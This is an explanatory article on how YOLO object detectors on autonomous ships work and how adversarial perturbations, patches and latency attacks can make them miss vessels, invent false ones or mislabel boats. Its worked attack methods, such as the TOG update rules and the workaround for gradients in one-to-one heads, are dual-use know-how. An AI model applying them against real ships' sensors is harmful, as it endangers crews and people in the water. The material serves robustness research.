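# Adversarial robustness of YOLO object detectors on autonomous ships

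## How an autonomous ship's camera detects objects, and what an attack on it is

An autonomous ship can do some or all of its navigation without a person at the controls. The International Maritime Organization (IMO), the United Nations shipping agency, calls it a maritime autonomous surface ship (MASS). Cameras do part of the human lookout's work on these ships and on ships that an operator steers from shore. Their images go to an object detector, a neural network that puts a box around each object it recognises and labels it, for example as a "vessel" or "buoy". The detector often belongs to the YOLO ("You Only Look Once") family, which is popular because it is fast enough for live video. Adversarial robustness is how well a detector keeps working when someone has deliberately altered its input to make it fail.

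Those alterations can be too faint for a person to notice. Most research on them concerns image classification, where a model gives a whole picture one label. Object detection, where the model must also locate each object, has had much less attention, according to *A Survey and Evaluation of Adversarial Attacks in Object Detection* (Nguyen, Zhang and colleagues, 2024). Even less research covers attacks at sea. *Investigating the Transferability of TOG Adversarial Attacks in YOLO Models* (Manasut, Ibtasham and colleagues, 2025) lists water reflections, shifting light, cluttered backgrounds and objects that partly hide one another as difficulties for any detector at sea.

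### What the camera adds to radar and AIS

Ships already have two electronic sources of information about traffic. Radar sends out radio pulses and measures the distance and motion of whatever reflects them. The automatic identification system (AIS) lets a vessel broadcast its own identity, position and type by radio. MarineLink's *SEA.AI, Anschütz to Integrate Machine Vision into Autonomics Navigation Suite* (2026) describes gaps in both. Radar can miss small or low targets and floating debris, particularly at close range or amid clutter (unwanted echoes, such as those from waves). AIS covers only vessels with an active transponder. A kayak, a drifting log or a person in the water may therefore appear on neither. Electronic charts show buoys, but not where a buoy has drifted after breaking loose.

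MarineLink reports that in August 2026 SEA.AI, a machine-vision company, and Anschütz, a supplier of ships' bridge equipment, agreed to add SEA.AI's technology to the Autonomics Navigation Suite, a set of components for autonomous and assisted navigation. SEA.AI's software classifies objects seen by optical and thermal cameras, such as vessels, buoys, debris and people in the water. The suite uses its picture of the surroundings to plan tracks that avoid collision and grounding and comply with the international collision regulations (COLREGs), in line with the IMO's new MASS Code. Design and validation of the integration were only beginning in August. The article doesn't name the software's network architecture, so the product illustrates the camera's job but isn't evidence that a particular ship uses YOLO.

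Collision avoidance in this arrangement still relies mainly on radar, charts and AIS. If an attack makes the camera miss a container ship, radar and AIS will normally still show it, but there may be no other sensor that can detect a swimmer the camera misses.

### One frame through a YOLO detector

YOLO is a one-stage detector that predicts boxes and classes in a single pass over the image. A two-stage detector such as Faster R-CNN first proposes regions that might hold an object and then classifies each one, which takes more computation. The choice of detector may also affect security. Nguyen and colleagues cite an earlier finding that one-stage detectors are easier to attack, partly because each of their internal features draws on a wider area of the image, so a local disturbance reaches more of them.

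The first step is to resize the camera's frame. A frame might be 1,920 pixels wide, while a common input size for YOLO is 640 pixels. Resizing it to 640 shrinks everything by a factor of three, so a boat 30 pixels wide becomes 10 pixels wide.

Layers of filters next turn the image into feature maps. A feature map is a grid in which each cell holds a list of numbers describing one part of the image. YOLO detectors normally predict from a fine, a medium and a coarse map. For a 640 × 640 pixel input, the cells are 8, 16 and 32 pixels wide, which gives grids of 80 × 80, 40 × 40 and 20 × 20 cells, or 8,400 cells in all. The detector uses the fine map to find small objects and the coarse map to find large ones.

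The network predicts the position and size of a box at every cell, along with a score for each class it was trained to detect. Many versions also predict objectness, a score for whether the box contains any object. These versions multiply objectness by the class score to get a confidence, so a box with an objectness of 0.9 and a "buoy" score of 0.8 has a confidence of 0.72.

Nearly all of these thousands of boxes cover empty water or sky and have scores close to zero. The detector discards boxes that score below a confidence threshold. Ultralytics, the company behind several of the most widely used YOLO versions, sets this threshold at 0.25 in the online demonstration of its current model. A lower threshold keeps more faint boats but also more false alarms.

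The surviving boxes still contain duplicates, because neighbouring cells tend to respond to the same object. To remove them, the software measures how much two boxes overlap, usually by intersection over union (IoU), which is the area the boxes share divided by the total area they cover. For example, suppose the true box is 40 pixels wide and 20 high, and the predicted box is the same size but 10 pixels too far to the right. They share 600 pixels and together cover 1,000, so their IoU is 0.6. If the error grows to 20 pixels, they share 400 of 1,200 pixels and the IoU drops to 0.33.

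Non-maximum suppression (NMS) uses this measure in a loop, as Manasut and colleagues describe. The algorithm takes the box with the highest confidence, deletes every remaining box whose IoU with it exceeds a set limit, moves the chosen box to the final list, and repeats with the boxes that are left. Suppose a fishing boat has produced three heavily overlapping boxes with confidences of 0.84, 0.79 and 0.41, and a buoy well away from it has produced one at 0.55. The algorithm keeps the 0.84 box, deletes the other two on the boat, and then keeps the buoy's box. Even without an attacker, NMS can reduce two real boats to one detection if they overlap heavily from the camera's viewpoint.

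Training sets the network's weights by minimising a loss, a number that measures how wrong the predictions are on labelled images. In YOLO versions with an objectness score, the loss is the sum of the errors in the boxes, objectness and classes. Most cells contain no object, so the original YOLO gave the objectness errors of empty boxes half weight to stop them outweighing the other errors. An attacker who can compute the loss can also search for image changes that increase it.

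### How the design has changed between versions

"YOLO" covers a decade of designs that differ in parts an attack may depend on. The original version divided a 448 × 448 image into 7 × 7 cells. Each cell predicted two boxes, each described by five numbers (a confidence, two coordinates, a width and a height). Both boxes shared one set of 20 class scores. This version was fast, but poor at detecting small or overlapping objects.

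YOLOv2 introduced anchors, which are template boxes of preset shapes. The network predicted a correction t to an anchor's width rather than the width itself, and the final width was the anchor's width times e^t. YOLOv3 added prediction at several scales and trained objectness with a target of 1 for the anchor that best matched a real object and 0 for the rest. YOLOv5, which Ultralytics released in 2020, kept anchors and added a routine that fits their shapes to the training images.

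YOLOv8, released in 2023, no longer uses anchors. *Ultralytics YOLO Evolution* (2025) describes how it predicts boxes directly from points on the feature map and computes boxes and classes in two separate branches. YOLOv8 also has no objectness score, so it uses the highest class score as the confidence. In YOLOv5, a low objectness score is enough to discard a box whatever its class, but an attacker who wants to hide a boat from YOLOv8 has to get every class score below the threshold.

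The newest designs do not need non-maximum suppression. YOLOv10, from 2024, has two sets of output layers, or heads. According to *ODverse33* (2025), a benchmark of YOLO versions, a one-to-many head produces several predictions per object during training, and a one-to-one head produces a single best prediction when the detector is in use. Because each object then gets only one box, there are no duplicates to remove.

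YOLO26, which Ultralytics released in January 2026 and still listed as its latest model in the autumn, has the same pair of heads, and either can run in service. The one-to-one head returns at most 300 detections and needs no NMS. The one-to-many head returns four box coordinates and the class scores for all 8,400 cells, with no objectness score, and needs NMS. *Ultralytics YOLO26* (Jocher, Qiu and colleagues, 2026), the developers' paper from June, names the one-to-one head as the default, but the current Ultralytics documentation names the one-to-many head, for its accuracy. The difference in accuracy is small. On COCO, a standard set of everyday photographs, the smallest model scores 40.9 with NMS and 40.1 without, and the largest scores 57.5 with NMS and 56.9 without.

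Whether the detector needs NMS can also depend on the hardware. According to Ultralytics, several export formats for small on-board processors cannot run the one-to-one head and fall back to the version that needs NMS. Knowing that a ship runs YOLO26 is therefore not enough to know how its detector removes duplicates.

| Version | Anchors | Separate objectness score | Duplicate boxes |
|---|---|---|---|
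| YOLOv3, YOLOv5 | Yes | Yes | NMS |
| YOLOv8 | No | No | NMS |
| YOLOv10 | No | No | One-to-one head, no NMS |
| YOLO26 | No | No | Either head; NMS by default in current software |

Two other changes in YOLO26 are relevant at sea. In earlier versions, training matched an object to the cells whose centres lay inside its box. If an object was smaller than the smallest cell, 8 pixels across, its box might contain no centre, so the object contributed nothing to training. Jocher and colleagues enlarge such boxes for the matching step only, so that every tiny object contributes to training. Versions from YOLOv8 to YOLO11 also could not normally draw a box wider than about 960 pixels, which might cut off a large, nearby ship in a high-resolution image. YOLO26 removes that limit.

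Its successor, YOLO27, was not yet available when Ultralytics announced it. According to *What Is YOLO27?*, a preview by Roboflow, which has a competing detector, the two smaller models predict from only two feature maps and use NMS by default. The two larger models replace the 8,400 cell-by-cell predictions with a transformer, a different type of network, which refines a fixed set of candidate objects and outputs final boxes directly.

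Published attack research lags behind these releases. The maritime experiments by Manasut and colleagues used two sizes each of YOLOv3, YOLOv5 and YOLOv8, all of which rely on NMS. Current Ultralytics software loads updated weights when a user requests YOLOv3 or YOLOv5, so a study that gives only the version name doesn't establish which model it attacked.

### Scoring a detector

Researchers score a detector by comparing its boxes with hand-drawn boxes. A prediction usually counts as correct if it has the right class and an IoU of at least 0.5 with a hand-drawn box that hasn't already been matched to another prediction. Precision is the share of predictions that are correct, and recall is the share of real objects that the detector found.

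Suppose a set of test images contains four vessels and the detector returns five "vessel" boxes, three of them correct. Precision is 3/5, or 0.6, and recall is 3/4, or 0.75. Both depend on the confidence threshold, since a stricter threshold usually raises precision and lowers recall. Average precision removes that dependence by ranking the boxes from most to least confident and measuring precision each time a new vessel is found. If the ranked boxes are correct, correct, wrong, correct and wrong, precision is 1/1 at the first vessel, 2/2 at the second and 3/4 at the third. The fourth vessel is never found, so it counts as zero. The average over the four vessels is (1 + 1 + 0.75 + 0) / 4, or about 0.69.

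Mean average precision at an IoU of 0.5, written mAP50, is the mean of this figure over all classes. If the same detector also scores 0.49 on buoys and detects no other classes, its mAP50 is 0.59. The COCO figures for YOLO26 above use a stricter metric, mAP50-95, which averages over IoU thresholds from 0.5 to 0.95. They are not comparable with mAP50 scores.

Most attack studies report the fall in mAP50, which is a crude measure of safety at sea. It treats a missed buoy and a missed ferry the same within their classes, and it does not separate missed objects from false detections. It also depends on the ranking of the confidence scores, not their size. An attack that cut every score to a third of its value would leave the ranking, and so the mAP50, unchanged. But a boat that had scored 0.6 would now score 0.2, and a ship with a confidence threshold of 0.25 would no longer report it.

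### Four ways for an image to go wrong

An adversarial perturbation is a change to an image, computed to make the model err. In its basic form, it alters the whole image slightly. Nguyen and colleagues write the altered image as x′ = x + δ, where x is the clean image and δ the perturbation, and require the distance between x′ and x to stay below a perturbation budget, ε. Researchers commonly apply this budget to each pixel separately. With ε = 8/255, a pixel value of 120 on the scale from 0 to 255 can become anything from 112 to 128, a change of up to about 3% of the full scale. Because the attacker sets exact pixel values, this is a digital attack, and it requires access to the data between the camera and the detector.

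An adversarial patch covers only one area of the image, but it can change the colours there without limit, so anyone can see it. An attacker can print the patch and attach it to a real surface. Unlike a digital perturbation, a printed patch must still work when the distance, angle and light change.

A poisoning attack takes place before the ship sails. The attacker adds altered images or false labels to the training data, which corrupts the weights the network learns. At sea, the detector may then fail on unaltered camera images, or on images that contain a simple trigger the attacker chose in advance.

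Natural corruption is image degradation that nobody designed, such as fog, glare, spray on the lens, motion blur or sensor noise. It can lower a detector's scores as much as an attack or more, and it is far more common. But it does not depend on the network, whereas an attacker searches the permitted changes to an image for one that causes errors. Good results in fog are therefore weak evidence that a detector will resist an attack.

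### What the attacker knows

In a white-box attack, the attacker has the target model's architecture and weights and can calculate how each pixel affects each output. In a black-box attack, the attacker has neither, but may be able to submit images and see the boxes and scores the model returns. Nguyen and colleagues add a grey-box category, in which the attacker has partial knowledge, such as the architecture but not the weights. They note that grey-box attacks are typically less effective than white-box ones.

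In a transfer attack, an attacker who doesn't have the target model computes the perturbation on another model, called a surrogate, and hopes it also works on the target. Manasut and colleagues use the term whenever the two models differ in architecture or training data.

White-box results show how badly an attack can degrade a detector, and are the right test for a defence. They are less useful for judging how likely an attack is, because the attacker needs the detector's weights and a shipping company has no reason to publish them. But YOLO's openness brings an attacker closer to white-box access. Anyone can download Ultralytics' pretrained models, whose 80 COCO classes include "boat" but not "buoy". A maritime developer has good reason to start from one of these models and retrain it on images of the sea, and an attacker can start from the same one.

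### Three errors and what they do to navigation

Nguyen and colleagues sort attacks on a detector's accuracy by their outcome, and three of their categories translate directly to the sea.

Object vanishing means the detector misses a vessel. The route planner then treats the water ahead as clear, and the ship holds its course and speed towards, for example, a rowing boat that doesn't show up on radar or AIS. A miss in a single frame rarely matters, because tracking software can keep following a vessel through a short gap in detections, but a miss that lasts for most of the approach leaves the ship too little time and distance to turn.

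In an object fabrication attack, the detector reports a vessel that isn't there. The ship slows or turns to avoid it, and in a busy channel the turn may take the ship towards real traffic or shallow ground. Nguyen and colleagues describe attacks that can also delay every detection by creating so many false boxes that NMS takes too long to sort them. YOLO26's one-to-one head has no NMS step to overload, but it outputs at most 300 boxes, so enough high-confidence false boxes would displace those of real objects.

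In a miscategorization, the detector puts the box in the right place but gives it the wrong class. This can be dangerous even though the vessel is detected, because the collision regulations assign duties by type of vessel. Suppose an autonomous motor ship in open water is on a crossing course with a sailing boat to port. The ship should give way, because a power-driven vessel must normally keep out of the way of one under sail. If the detector labels the sailing boat a motorboat, the planner instead applies the rule for two power-driven vessels, under which the one with the other on its starboard side gives way. That would be the boat, so the ship holds its course. The boat's skipper correctly expects the ship to give way and holds course too.

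## How a small perturbation makes YOLO miss or invent objects

Training a detector adjusts the network's weights to lower the loss on fixed images. An attacker uses the same calculation to adjust the image instead of the weights. *TOG* (Chow, Liu and colleagues, 2020) describes its attacks as training in reverse.

### The loss and its gradient

YOLO's loss combines box, objectness and class errors, and the objectness error matters most for the attacks below. For one candidate box, this error is usually a binary cross-entropy, which equals −ln(C) if the box should contain an object and −ln(1 − C) if it should not, where C is the predicted objectness. A box on a real boat adds 0.11 to the loss when its objectness is 0.9, and 2.30 when it is 0.1. An image change that raises the error therefore lowers the objectness of a box on a boat, but raises the objectness of a box on empty water.

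*Benchmarking Adversarial Robustness and Adversarial Training Strategies for Object Detection* (Winter, Martini and colleagues, 2026) describes an attack as a search for the perturbation δ that maximizes the loss L(x + δ, y) without changing any pixel value by more than ε. Here x is the image and y is the set of correct boxes and labels. An attacker who wants a particular error can instead replace y with a false answer, such as "no objects", and minimize the loss.

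A 640 × 640 colour image has three values per pixel, which gives the detector 1,228,800 inputs. The gradient of the loss, written ∇L, contains one number for each input, the rate at which the loss changes when that input rises slightly. Backpropagation, the standard method for computing gradients in training, finds all of these numbers in one backward pass through the network, whereas testing the inputs one at a time would take more than a million runs of the detector. Backpropagation requires the network's weights, so these are white-box attacks.

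### From one step to many

The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) takes a single step:

x′ = x + ε · sign(∇L(x))

The sign function keeps only the direction of each gradient value, so an input rises by ε if its gradient is positive and falls by ε if it is negative. An input with a gradient of 0.0002 changes as much as one with a gradient of 0.00001. This makes sense because ε limits each input separately, so changing one input less would not allow a larger change to another.

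FGSM trusts a gradient measured at the original image, and the gradient changes as the image changes. Iterative FGSM takes several smaller steps of size α and recomputes the gradient after each:

x(t+1) = clip[ x(t) + α · sign(∇L(x(t))) ]

The clip operation pulls back any value that is more than ε from the original or outside the valid range of 0 to 255.

Momentum FGSM adds a memory of earlier steps. It keeps a running direction g and moves the image along the sign of g:

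g(t+1) = μ · g(t) + ∇L(x(t)) / ‖∇L(x(t))‖₁

x(t+1) = clip[ x(t) + α · sign(g(t+1)) ]

The factor μ sets how much of the previous direction carries over into the next step. Dividing each gradient by the sum of its absolute values puts the gradients from all steps on the same scale. Directions that recur from step to step build up, and those that keep reversing cancel out. Researchers use momentum mainly for transfer attacks, since a steadier direction is less likely to depend on features specific to the surrogate model.

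Projected gradient descent (PGD) repeats the same step as iterative FGSM but usually starts from a random point within the budget. An attacker can run it from several starting points and keep the result that most degrades detection, which lowers the risk of getting stuck where the gradient is uninformative. "Projection" means returning the image to the permitted set, which for a per-pixel budget is the same as clipping. People often use "PGD" loosely for any multi-step attack of this kind.

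Choi and Tian (2022), in *Adversarial Attack and Defense of YOLO Detectors in Autonomous Driving Scenarios*, compared single-step and multi-step attacks on the objectness loss of a YOLOv4 detector. The detector's mAP50 was 80.1% on clean images from KITTI, a set of street scenes filmed from a car. One FGSM step with a budget of 8/255 cut that by 27.3 percentage points. Ten PGD steps, which let the attacker adjust the perturbation along the way, cut it by 42.6 points with a quarter of the budget (2/255).

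### A worked example: hiding one boat

Suppose a detector reports a boat with a confidence of 0.75, and the ship ignores anything below 0.25. In a version without objectness, such as YOLOv8, the network computes an unbounded number called a logit, z, and converts it to a confidence p = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)). A confidence of 0.75 corresponds to a logit of ln(0.75 / 0.25), or about +1.1, and a confidence of 0.25 to about −1.1. To bring the boat's confidence down to the threshold, an attacker has to lower the logit by about 2.2.

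As a linear approximation, the change in the logit is the sum, over all inputs, of each input's gradient times its change. If every input moves by 8/255 in the direction that lowers the logit, all the contributions have the same sign. With pixel values scaled to run from 0 to 1, 8/255 is 0.0314, and the average gradient magnitude the attacker needs is

2.2 / (1,228,800 × 0.0314) ≈ 0.00006 per input.

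At this sensitivity, moving a single input across its entire range would change the logit by only 0.00006. The attack succeeds because it changes more than a million inputs, and each change moves the logit a negligible amount in the same direction.

Random noise of the same size lacks that coordination. If each input moved up or down by 8/255 at random, most contributions would cancel, and the typical total would grow with the square root of the number of inputs (a square root of about 1,109 here). The logit would shift by about 0.002, and the confidence would stay at 0.75 to two decimal places.

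In experiments, random noise has not produced the false detections that a computed perturbation of the same strength does. In *Phantom Sponges*, Shapira, Zolfi and colleagues (2022) tried to flood YOLO detectors with false boxes and found that randomly coloured noise within the same limit on perturbation size did not work. In a small check on six frames in *TrackFlood*, Gu, Singh-Smith and colleagues (2026) counted an average of 7.5 detections per frame on clean images, 7.3 and 7.7 with two kinds of random noise, and 10.5 with a computed perturbation of the same strength.

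The attacker needs an average gradient of 0.00006, which is not a measurement from a real detector. In practice, pixels near the boat normally affect the score far more than distant sky does. If only a tenth of the inputs affected the score, their average gradient would have to be ten times as large. With a budget of 2/255, the attacker would need an average gradient of about 0.00023 across the whole image. The gradient also shifts as the image changes, so a single step based on the original image can change the score by less or more than expected.

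To hide the fishing boat in the earlier NMS example, an attack must push all three of its boxes below the threshold. If it removed only the 0.84 box, NMS would keep the 0.79 box and the ship would still detect the boat. An attack on the detector's loss automatically targets all three, because the loss adds up the errors of every candidate box.

### TOG: one update rule, several attacks

Targeted objectness gradient attacks (TOG) turn this method into a family by changing the answer the attacker aims for. Chow and colleagues use one rule for all of them:

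x(t+1) = Π[ x(t) − α · sign(∇L*(x(t), O*)) ]

Here Π is the projection back into the budget, O* is the target set of detections, and L* is the loss the attacker chose. The minus sign means each step lowers L*. Unlike PGD with a random start, TOG begins from the clean image. It stops when the attack succeeds or after a fixed number of steps (ten in these experiments).

The table shows the choices in the first TOG paper and the results for a YOLOv3 detector on PASCAL VOC, a standard set of everyday photographs with 20 classes. The detector's mAP on clean images was 83.4%, and the perturbation budget was about 8/255.

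| Attack | Target detections | Effect on the training loss | mAP under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vanishing | None | Lowers it | 0.3% |
| Fabrication | The detector's own original output | Raises it | 1.4% |
| Mislabelling, most likely class | Original boxes, each with its second-ranked class | Lowers it | 4.6% |
| Mislabelling, least likely class | Original boxes, each with its lowest-ranked class | Lowers it | 1.7% |
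| Universal | None, across many training images | Lowers it | 14.2% |

In a vanishing attack, which makes YOLO miss objects, the attacker treats an empty sea as the correct answer and changes the image step by step to reduce the loss. Every confident box counts as an error, so each step lowers the boxes' confidence scores.

Fabrication sets L* to the negative of the training loss, so each step changes the image to move the detector's output away from the original. The original output has thousands of empty candidate boxes and only a few real objects, so the easiest way to raise the total error is to make empty boxes look occupied.

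To make the detector mislabel objects, the attacker keeps the original boxes and changes their labels. The most likely wrong label is the class the detector already ranked second, which for a sailing boat might be "motorboat". That error would seem plausible to a person checking the output, and it could make a ship apply the wrong collision rule.

These three attacks compute a new perturbation for each image. On a smaller YOLOv3 model, the vanishing attack took 0.37 seconds per image, too slow for live video at ordinary frame rates. The universal attack avoids this delay by computing one perturbation in advance and adding it to every image. For the same model, Chow and colleagues computed the perturbation from 12,800 training images, which took eight hours. Adding it to a new image then took little more than a thousandth of a second. The universal attack can be much weaker, however. SSD512,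 a one-stage detector from another family, kept an mAP of 46.2% under it, compared with 9.9% under the vanishing attack. The universal attack is white-box by the usual definition, because Chow and colleagues computed each perturbation with the victim model's own weights. They call it black-box because it needs no access to the model once it is running.

One perturbation can work across a wide range of distances. *Adversarial AI image perturbation attack invariant to object scale and type* (van Lier, den Hollander and Kuijf, 2024) tested a universal TOG vanishing attack on a YOLOv3 detector of military and civilian vehicles, filmed from 1,000 metres or more. The perturbation, computed only from vehicles at 1,500 metres with a budget of 8/255, lowered the detector's mAP at the other distances by a median of more than 95%. A perturbation computed from two vehicle types did as well on the seven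 others. A vessel changes size in the image as it approaches, so the result suggests that an attacker would not need a new perturbation for each stage of an encounter. However, the test used land vehicles, and the attackers had complete knowledge of the detector.

Later in 2020, *Understanding Object Detection Through An Adversarial Lens*, by Chow, Liu and colleagues, revised the attacks. The vanishing attack now uses only the objectness loss, with an empty image as the target, and the fabrication attack uses the same loss with the sign reversed. The first paper's fabrication formula reappears almost unchanged as an "untargeted" attack, meant to cause errors of any kind. In four example photographs, this untargeted attack produced false objects in three and made both cats disappear from the fourth. Results reported as "TOG fabrication" may therefore come from different attacks, depending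 on which paper a study followed.

mAP does not distinguish between types of error, so the later paper adds a success rate for each goal. The vanishing rate is the share of originally detected objects that no box covers after the attack. The mislabelling rate is the share of those objects that keep their box but receive the chosen wrong label. The fabrication rate is the share of images with more boxes than before, regardless of how many more. Researchers still use TOG as a standard test. *LipSSD* (2026), which proposes a more robust detector, reports vanishing, fabrication and mislabelling separately and allows 50 steps instead of ten.

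### Why the objectness score is a weak point

According to Shapira and colleagues, YOLO discards any box whose objectness score is below the confidence threshold before multiplying that score by the class score. To suppress a box, an attacker therefore only has to lower its objectness score.

Choi and Tian tested how much this matters by attacking each part of YOLOv4's loss separately. They used KITTI and a traffic-related subset of COCO, on which the clean mAP50 was 66.1%. The table shows how many percentage points mAP50 fell after ten PGD steps with a perturbation budget of 8/255.

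| Part of the loss attacked | KITTI | COCO traffic |
|---|---|---|
| Box position | 10.7 | 3.2 |
| Class | 9.6 | 3.6 |
| Objectness | 55.8 | 47.1 |
| All three together | 55.5 | 46.9 |

The paper's abstract describes the objectness attack as "45.17% and 43.50% more effective" than attacks on the box or class losses. Those figures are percentage-point differences from the stronger of the other two attacks (55.83 − 10.66 on KITTI and 47.08 − 3.58 on COCO traffic). The objectness attack caused a fall about five times as large on KITTI and 13 times as large on COCO traffic.

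Attacking the whole training loss worked almost exactly as well as attacking objectness alone. An attacker doesn't need to know that objectness is the weak point, because attacking the ordinary training loss already exploits it.

Choi and Tian suggest that attacking the objectness loss works well because its gradients partly align with those of the box and class losses, which conflict with each other. Their evidence is weak, a two-dimensional plot of perturbed versions of one image. The loss formulas offer a simpler explanation. YOLOv4 counts box and class errors only where a real object exists, but it counts objectness errors for every candidate box. Raising the class error can make the detector mistake a car for a cyclist, but it doesn't directly push the detector to invent objects on an empty road. Raising the objectness error does, and the paper's example images show many false boxes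 under this attack.

Choi and Tian's comparison is now mainly of historical interest. Chow and colleagues had built attacks on objectness two years earlier, and there seems to be no direct repeat of the test on newer YOLO versions. *Robustness Analysis against Adversarial Patch Attacks in Fully Unmanned Stores* (2025) supports the finding for one-stage detectors, noting that lowering the class score may not hide an object if its objectness score is high. It also finds that lowering objectness alone may not be enough against the two-stage Faster R-CNN, because a second stage examines each region again.

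### What replaces objectness in newer versions

In YOLOv8 and its successors, the class scores also indicate whether a cell contains an object. In training, YOLOv8 applies the class loss to every cell, with a target of zero for every class in cells without an object. Its class loss therefore combines the roles of YOLOv4's objectness and class losses, so the weak results for class attacks in the table above do not apply to YOLOv8.

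Hiding an object is therefore harder than inventing one. An attacker can invent a buoy by raising one class score above the threshold in a single cell, but hiding a boat requires lowering every class score below the threshold in every cell that responds to it. If the score for "sailing boat" falls but the score for "motorboat" stays above the threshold of 0.25, the detector still reports a vessel, with the wrong label.

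Attacks have made YOLOv8 both miss objects and invent them. *Distortion-Aware Adversarial Attacks on Bounding Boxes of Object Detectors* (2024) reports perturbations that lowered its confidence scores until it missed objects. *Overload* (2023), an attack designed to produce as many boxes as possible, produced a median of 8,313 per image, out of the 8,400 that YOLOv8 can predict.

YOLOv10 and YOLO26 present a practical obstacle to attackers when they use the one-to-one head, because the software returns only a short list of final boxes and cuts the connection through which gradients would flow back to the image. In *TrackFlood*, Gu and colleagues got around this by rerunning the head with the connection restored and reading the scores of all 8,400 candidates before the software selected the best. In one street scene, a perturbation of 8/255 raised YOLO26's detections from 7 to 40. Removing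 the objectness score and NMS made the attack harder to program but did not prevent it. These experiments only added false boxes, so they do not show how easily an attacker could hide a real object from YOLO26.

### How false boxes slow the detector down

A YOLO network performs the same number of calculations on any image of a given size, but NMS does more work when more boxes pass the confidence threshold, so many false boxes can delay the output. In the worst case, no boxes overlap, so NMS removes none and compares every pair, making n(n − 1)/2 comparisons for n boxes. That is 4,950 comparisons for 100 boxes and about 35 million for 8,400.

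The number of comparisons in this worst case grows quadratically, because the comparisons in successive rounds add up and do not multiply. Shapira and colleagues call the growth factorial, which would be far more severe, but Gu, Gao and colleagues (2026) also describe it as roughly quadratic in *Deep Learning Latency Attacks and Defenses*, a survey of attacks on processing time. They note that the actual time depends on the software and on any limit on the number of boxes.

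*Phantom Sponges* was the first attack on a detector's processing time. The loss for its universal perturbation has three terms. One raises the confidence of rejected boxes just to the threshold. Another shrinks the boxes so that they overlap less and NMS keeps more of them. The last preserves the detection of real objects, which makes the attack less likely to be noticed. Against a small YOLOv5 model, the attack increased processing time by 45% while the detector still found 77% of the original objects. In a video test, processing slowed from about 40 to about 16 frames per second.

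An attacker has to trade delay against concealment, because adding more boxes can make the detector lose more real objects. When Shapira and colleagues dropped the term that protects real objects, about 19,200 boxes reached NMS, but the detector found only 18% of the original objects. With more weight on protecting them, the attack added about 13,800 boxes and the detector found 56%. At sea, the more aggressive setting would make the detector miss vessels as well as slow it down. *Overload*, which does not try to preserve the original detections, reported processing times up to ten times as long.

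*Latency NMS Attacks*, a 2025 paper by Monteuuis and colleagues, re-tested four published attacks, including *Phantom Sponges* and *Overload*, and found much smaller effects. The tests covered 15 YOLO models and seven hardware platforms. The attacks did not transfer between YOLO versions, or even between sizes of the same version. The universal perturbations also failed when the images came from a different dataset. The paper concludes that when NMS runs on a graphics processor, the models cannot produce enough boxes to exceed time limits of 100 to 500 milliseconds.

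The delay an attack causes depends on the hardware and the YOLO version. According to the survey by Gu and colleagues, an attack on YOLOv5 could delay the output by up to two seconds if NMS ran on an ordinary processor, because YOLOv5 can pass about 25,000 boxes to NMS. YOLOv8 can pass only about 8,000, which kept the delay below half a second. According to the survey, the re-test timed NMS with artificial sets of boxes rather than timing each attack on each platform. The re-test is good evidence that the early figures do not generalise, but it doesn't rule out a delay on a particular ship's hardware.

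Ultralytics software normally reports at most 300 detections per image. This limits how many false boxes are passed to the tracker, which links detections from frame to frame. It doesn't reduce the work of NMS, because the limit applies after NMS has finished.

In YOLO versions without NMS, the delay appears in the tracker. The tracker compares each new detection with each object it is already following, so 100 detections and 50 tracked objects require 5,000 comparisons. False objects can also stay in its memory for many frames and add to its work later. *TrackFlood* measured this delay on a small computer of the kind used in vehicles. The detector's running time stayed within 1% of normal. With a universal perturbation of 8/255 and a common tracker, the total time for detection and tracking rose by 47% for YOLOv10 and 18% for YOLO26, and no frame missed its 33-millisecond deadline. At 32/255,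 a much more visible change, the total time rose to as much as 13.5 times normal with a different tracker, and every frame missed the deadline.

Those deadlines come from road traffic. A ship at 15 knots travels about 4 metres in half a second and 15 metres in two seconds, which is little compared with the distance a large ship needs to turn or stop. A brief delay is therefore less dangerous at sea than on a road, unless late frames pile up and the ship's picture of the traffic falls further behind. The false boxes are the more immediate problem, because the route planner may try to steer the ship around them.

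## Why distant boats, glare and weather leave little margin for error

To hide a boat, an attacker has to push the detector's confidence in it below the ship's detection threshold. Distance and bad weather can both lower that confidence before any attack, so the attacker has less to change.

### How many pixels a boat gets

The size of an object in an image depends on the camera's focal length, which can be expressed in pixels. For a camera 1,920 pixels wide with a 65-degree field of view, it is

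f = (1,920 / 2) / tan(65° / 2) ≈ 1,507 pixels.

An object near the middle of the picture spans f × (width / distance) pixels, where f is the camera's focal length in pixels. With f = 1,507, a 10-metre boat seen side-on at one nautical mile (1,852 metres) spans about 8 pixels. Resizing the frame to 640 pixels reduces that to 2.7.

| Object | Distance | Width in full frame (pixels) | Width after resizing to 640 (pixels) |
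|---|---|---|---|
| 200-metre ship, side-on | 1 nautical mile | 163 | 54 |
| 10-metre boat, side-on | 1 nautical mile | 8.1 | 2.7 |
| Same boat, bow-on (3 metres wide) | 1 nautical mile | 2.4 | 0.8 |
| 10-metre boat, side-on | 0.5 nautical miles | 16.3 | 5.4 |
| Swimmer, 0.5 metres visible | 200 metres | 3.8 | 1.3 |

The finest grid in a standard YOLO detector has cells 8 pixels wide, so the resized boat at one nautical mile covers about a third of a cell's width. If the boat stands 2 metres above the water, it is about half a pixel high, so its pixels also take in sea or sky, which weakens its contrast before the image reaches the network.

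Such a small boat may also contribute little to training. YOLOv8, for example, learns to detect an object only from grid cells whose centres lie inside the object's box. A box of 2.7 by 0.54 pixels, placed at random on an 8-pixel grid, contains a cell centre about 2% of the time (2.7 × 0.54 / 64).

Small errors in position also matter more. If the predicted box is shifted sideways by one resized pixel, its IoU with the boat's true box is 1.7 / 3.7, or 0.46, and the detection counts as wrong. The same error on the 200-metre ship leaves an IoU of 0.96.

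The boat becomes 8 pixels wide in the resized image, the width of one grid cell, at about 630 metres. If it is drifting in the path of a ship travelling at 15 knots, the ship will reach it in just over 80 seconds.

### What higher resolution costs

One remedy is to run the network on the full 1,920-pixel frame, which has nine times as many pixels as the resized one and so takes roughly nine times the computation. Another is tiling, in which the software cuts the frame into pieces and runs the detector on each at full resolution. A 1,920 × 1,080 frame needs at least six tiles of 640 × 640 pixels, and more if the tiles overlap enough that a boat cut off at the edge of one appears whole in the next. Distant boats appear near the horizon, so the software could tile only the strip around the horizon, provided it allowed for the camera's pitch and roll.

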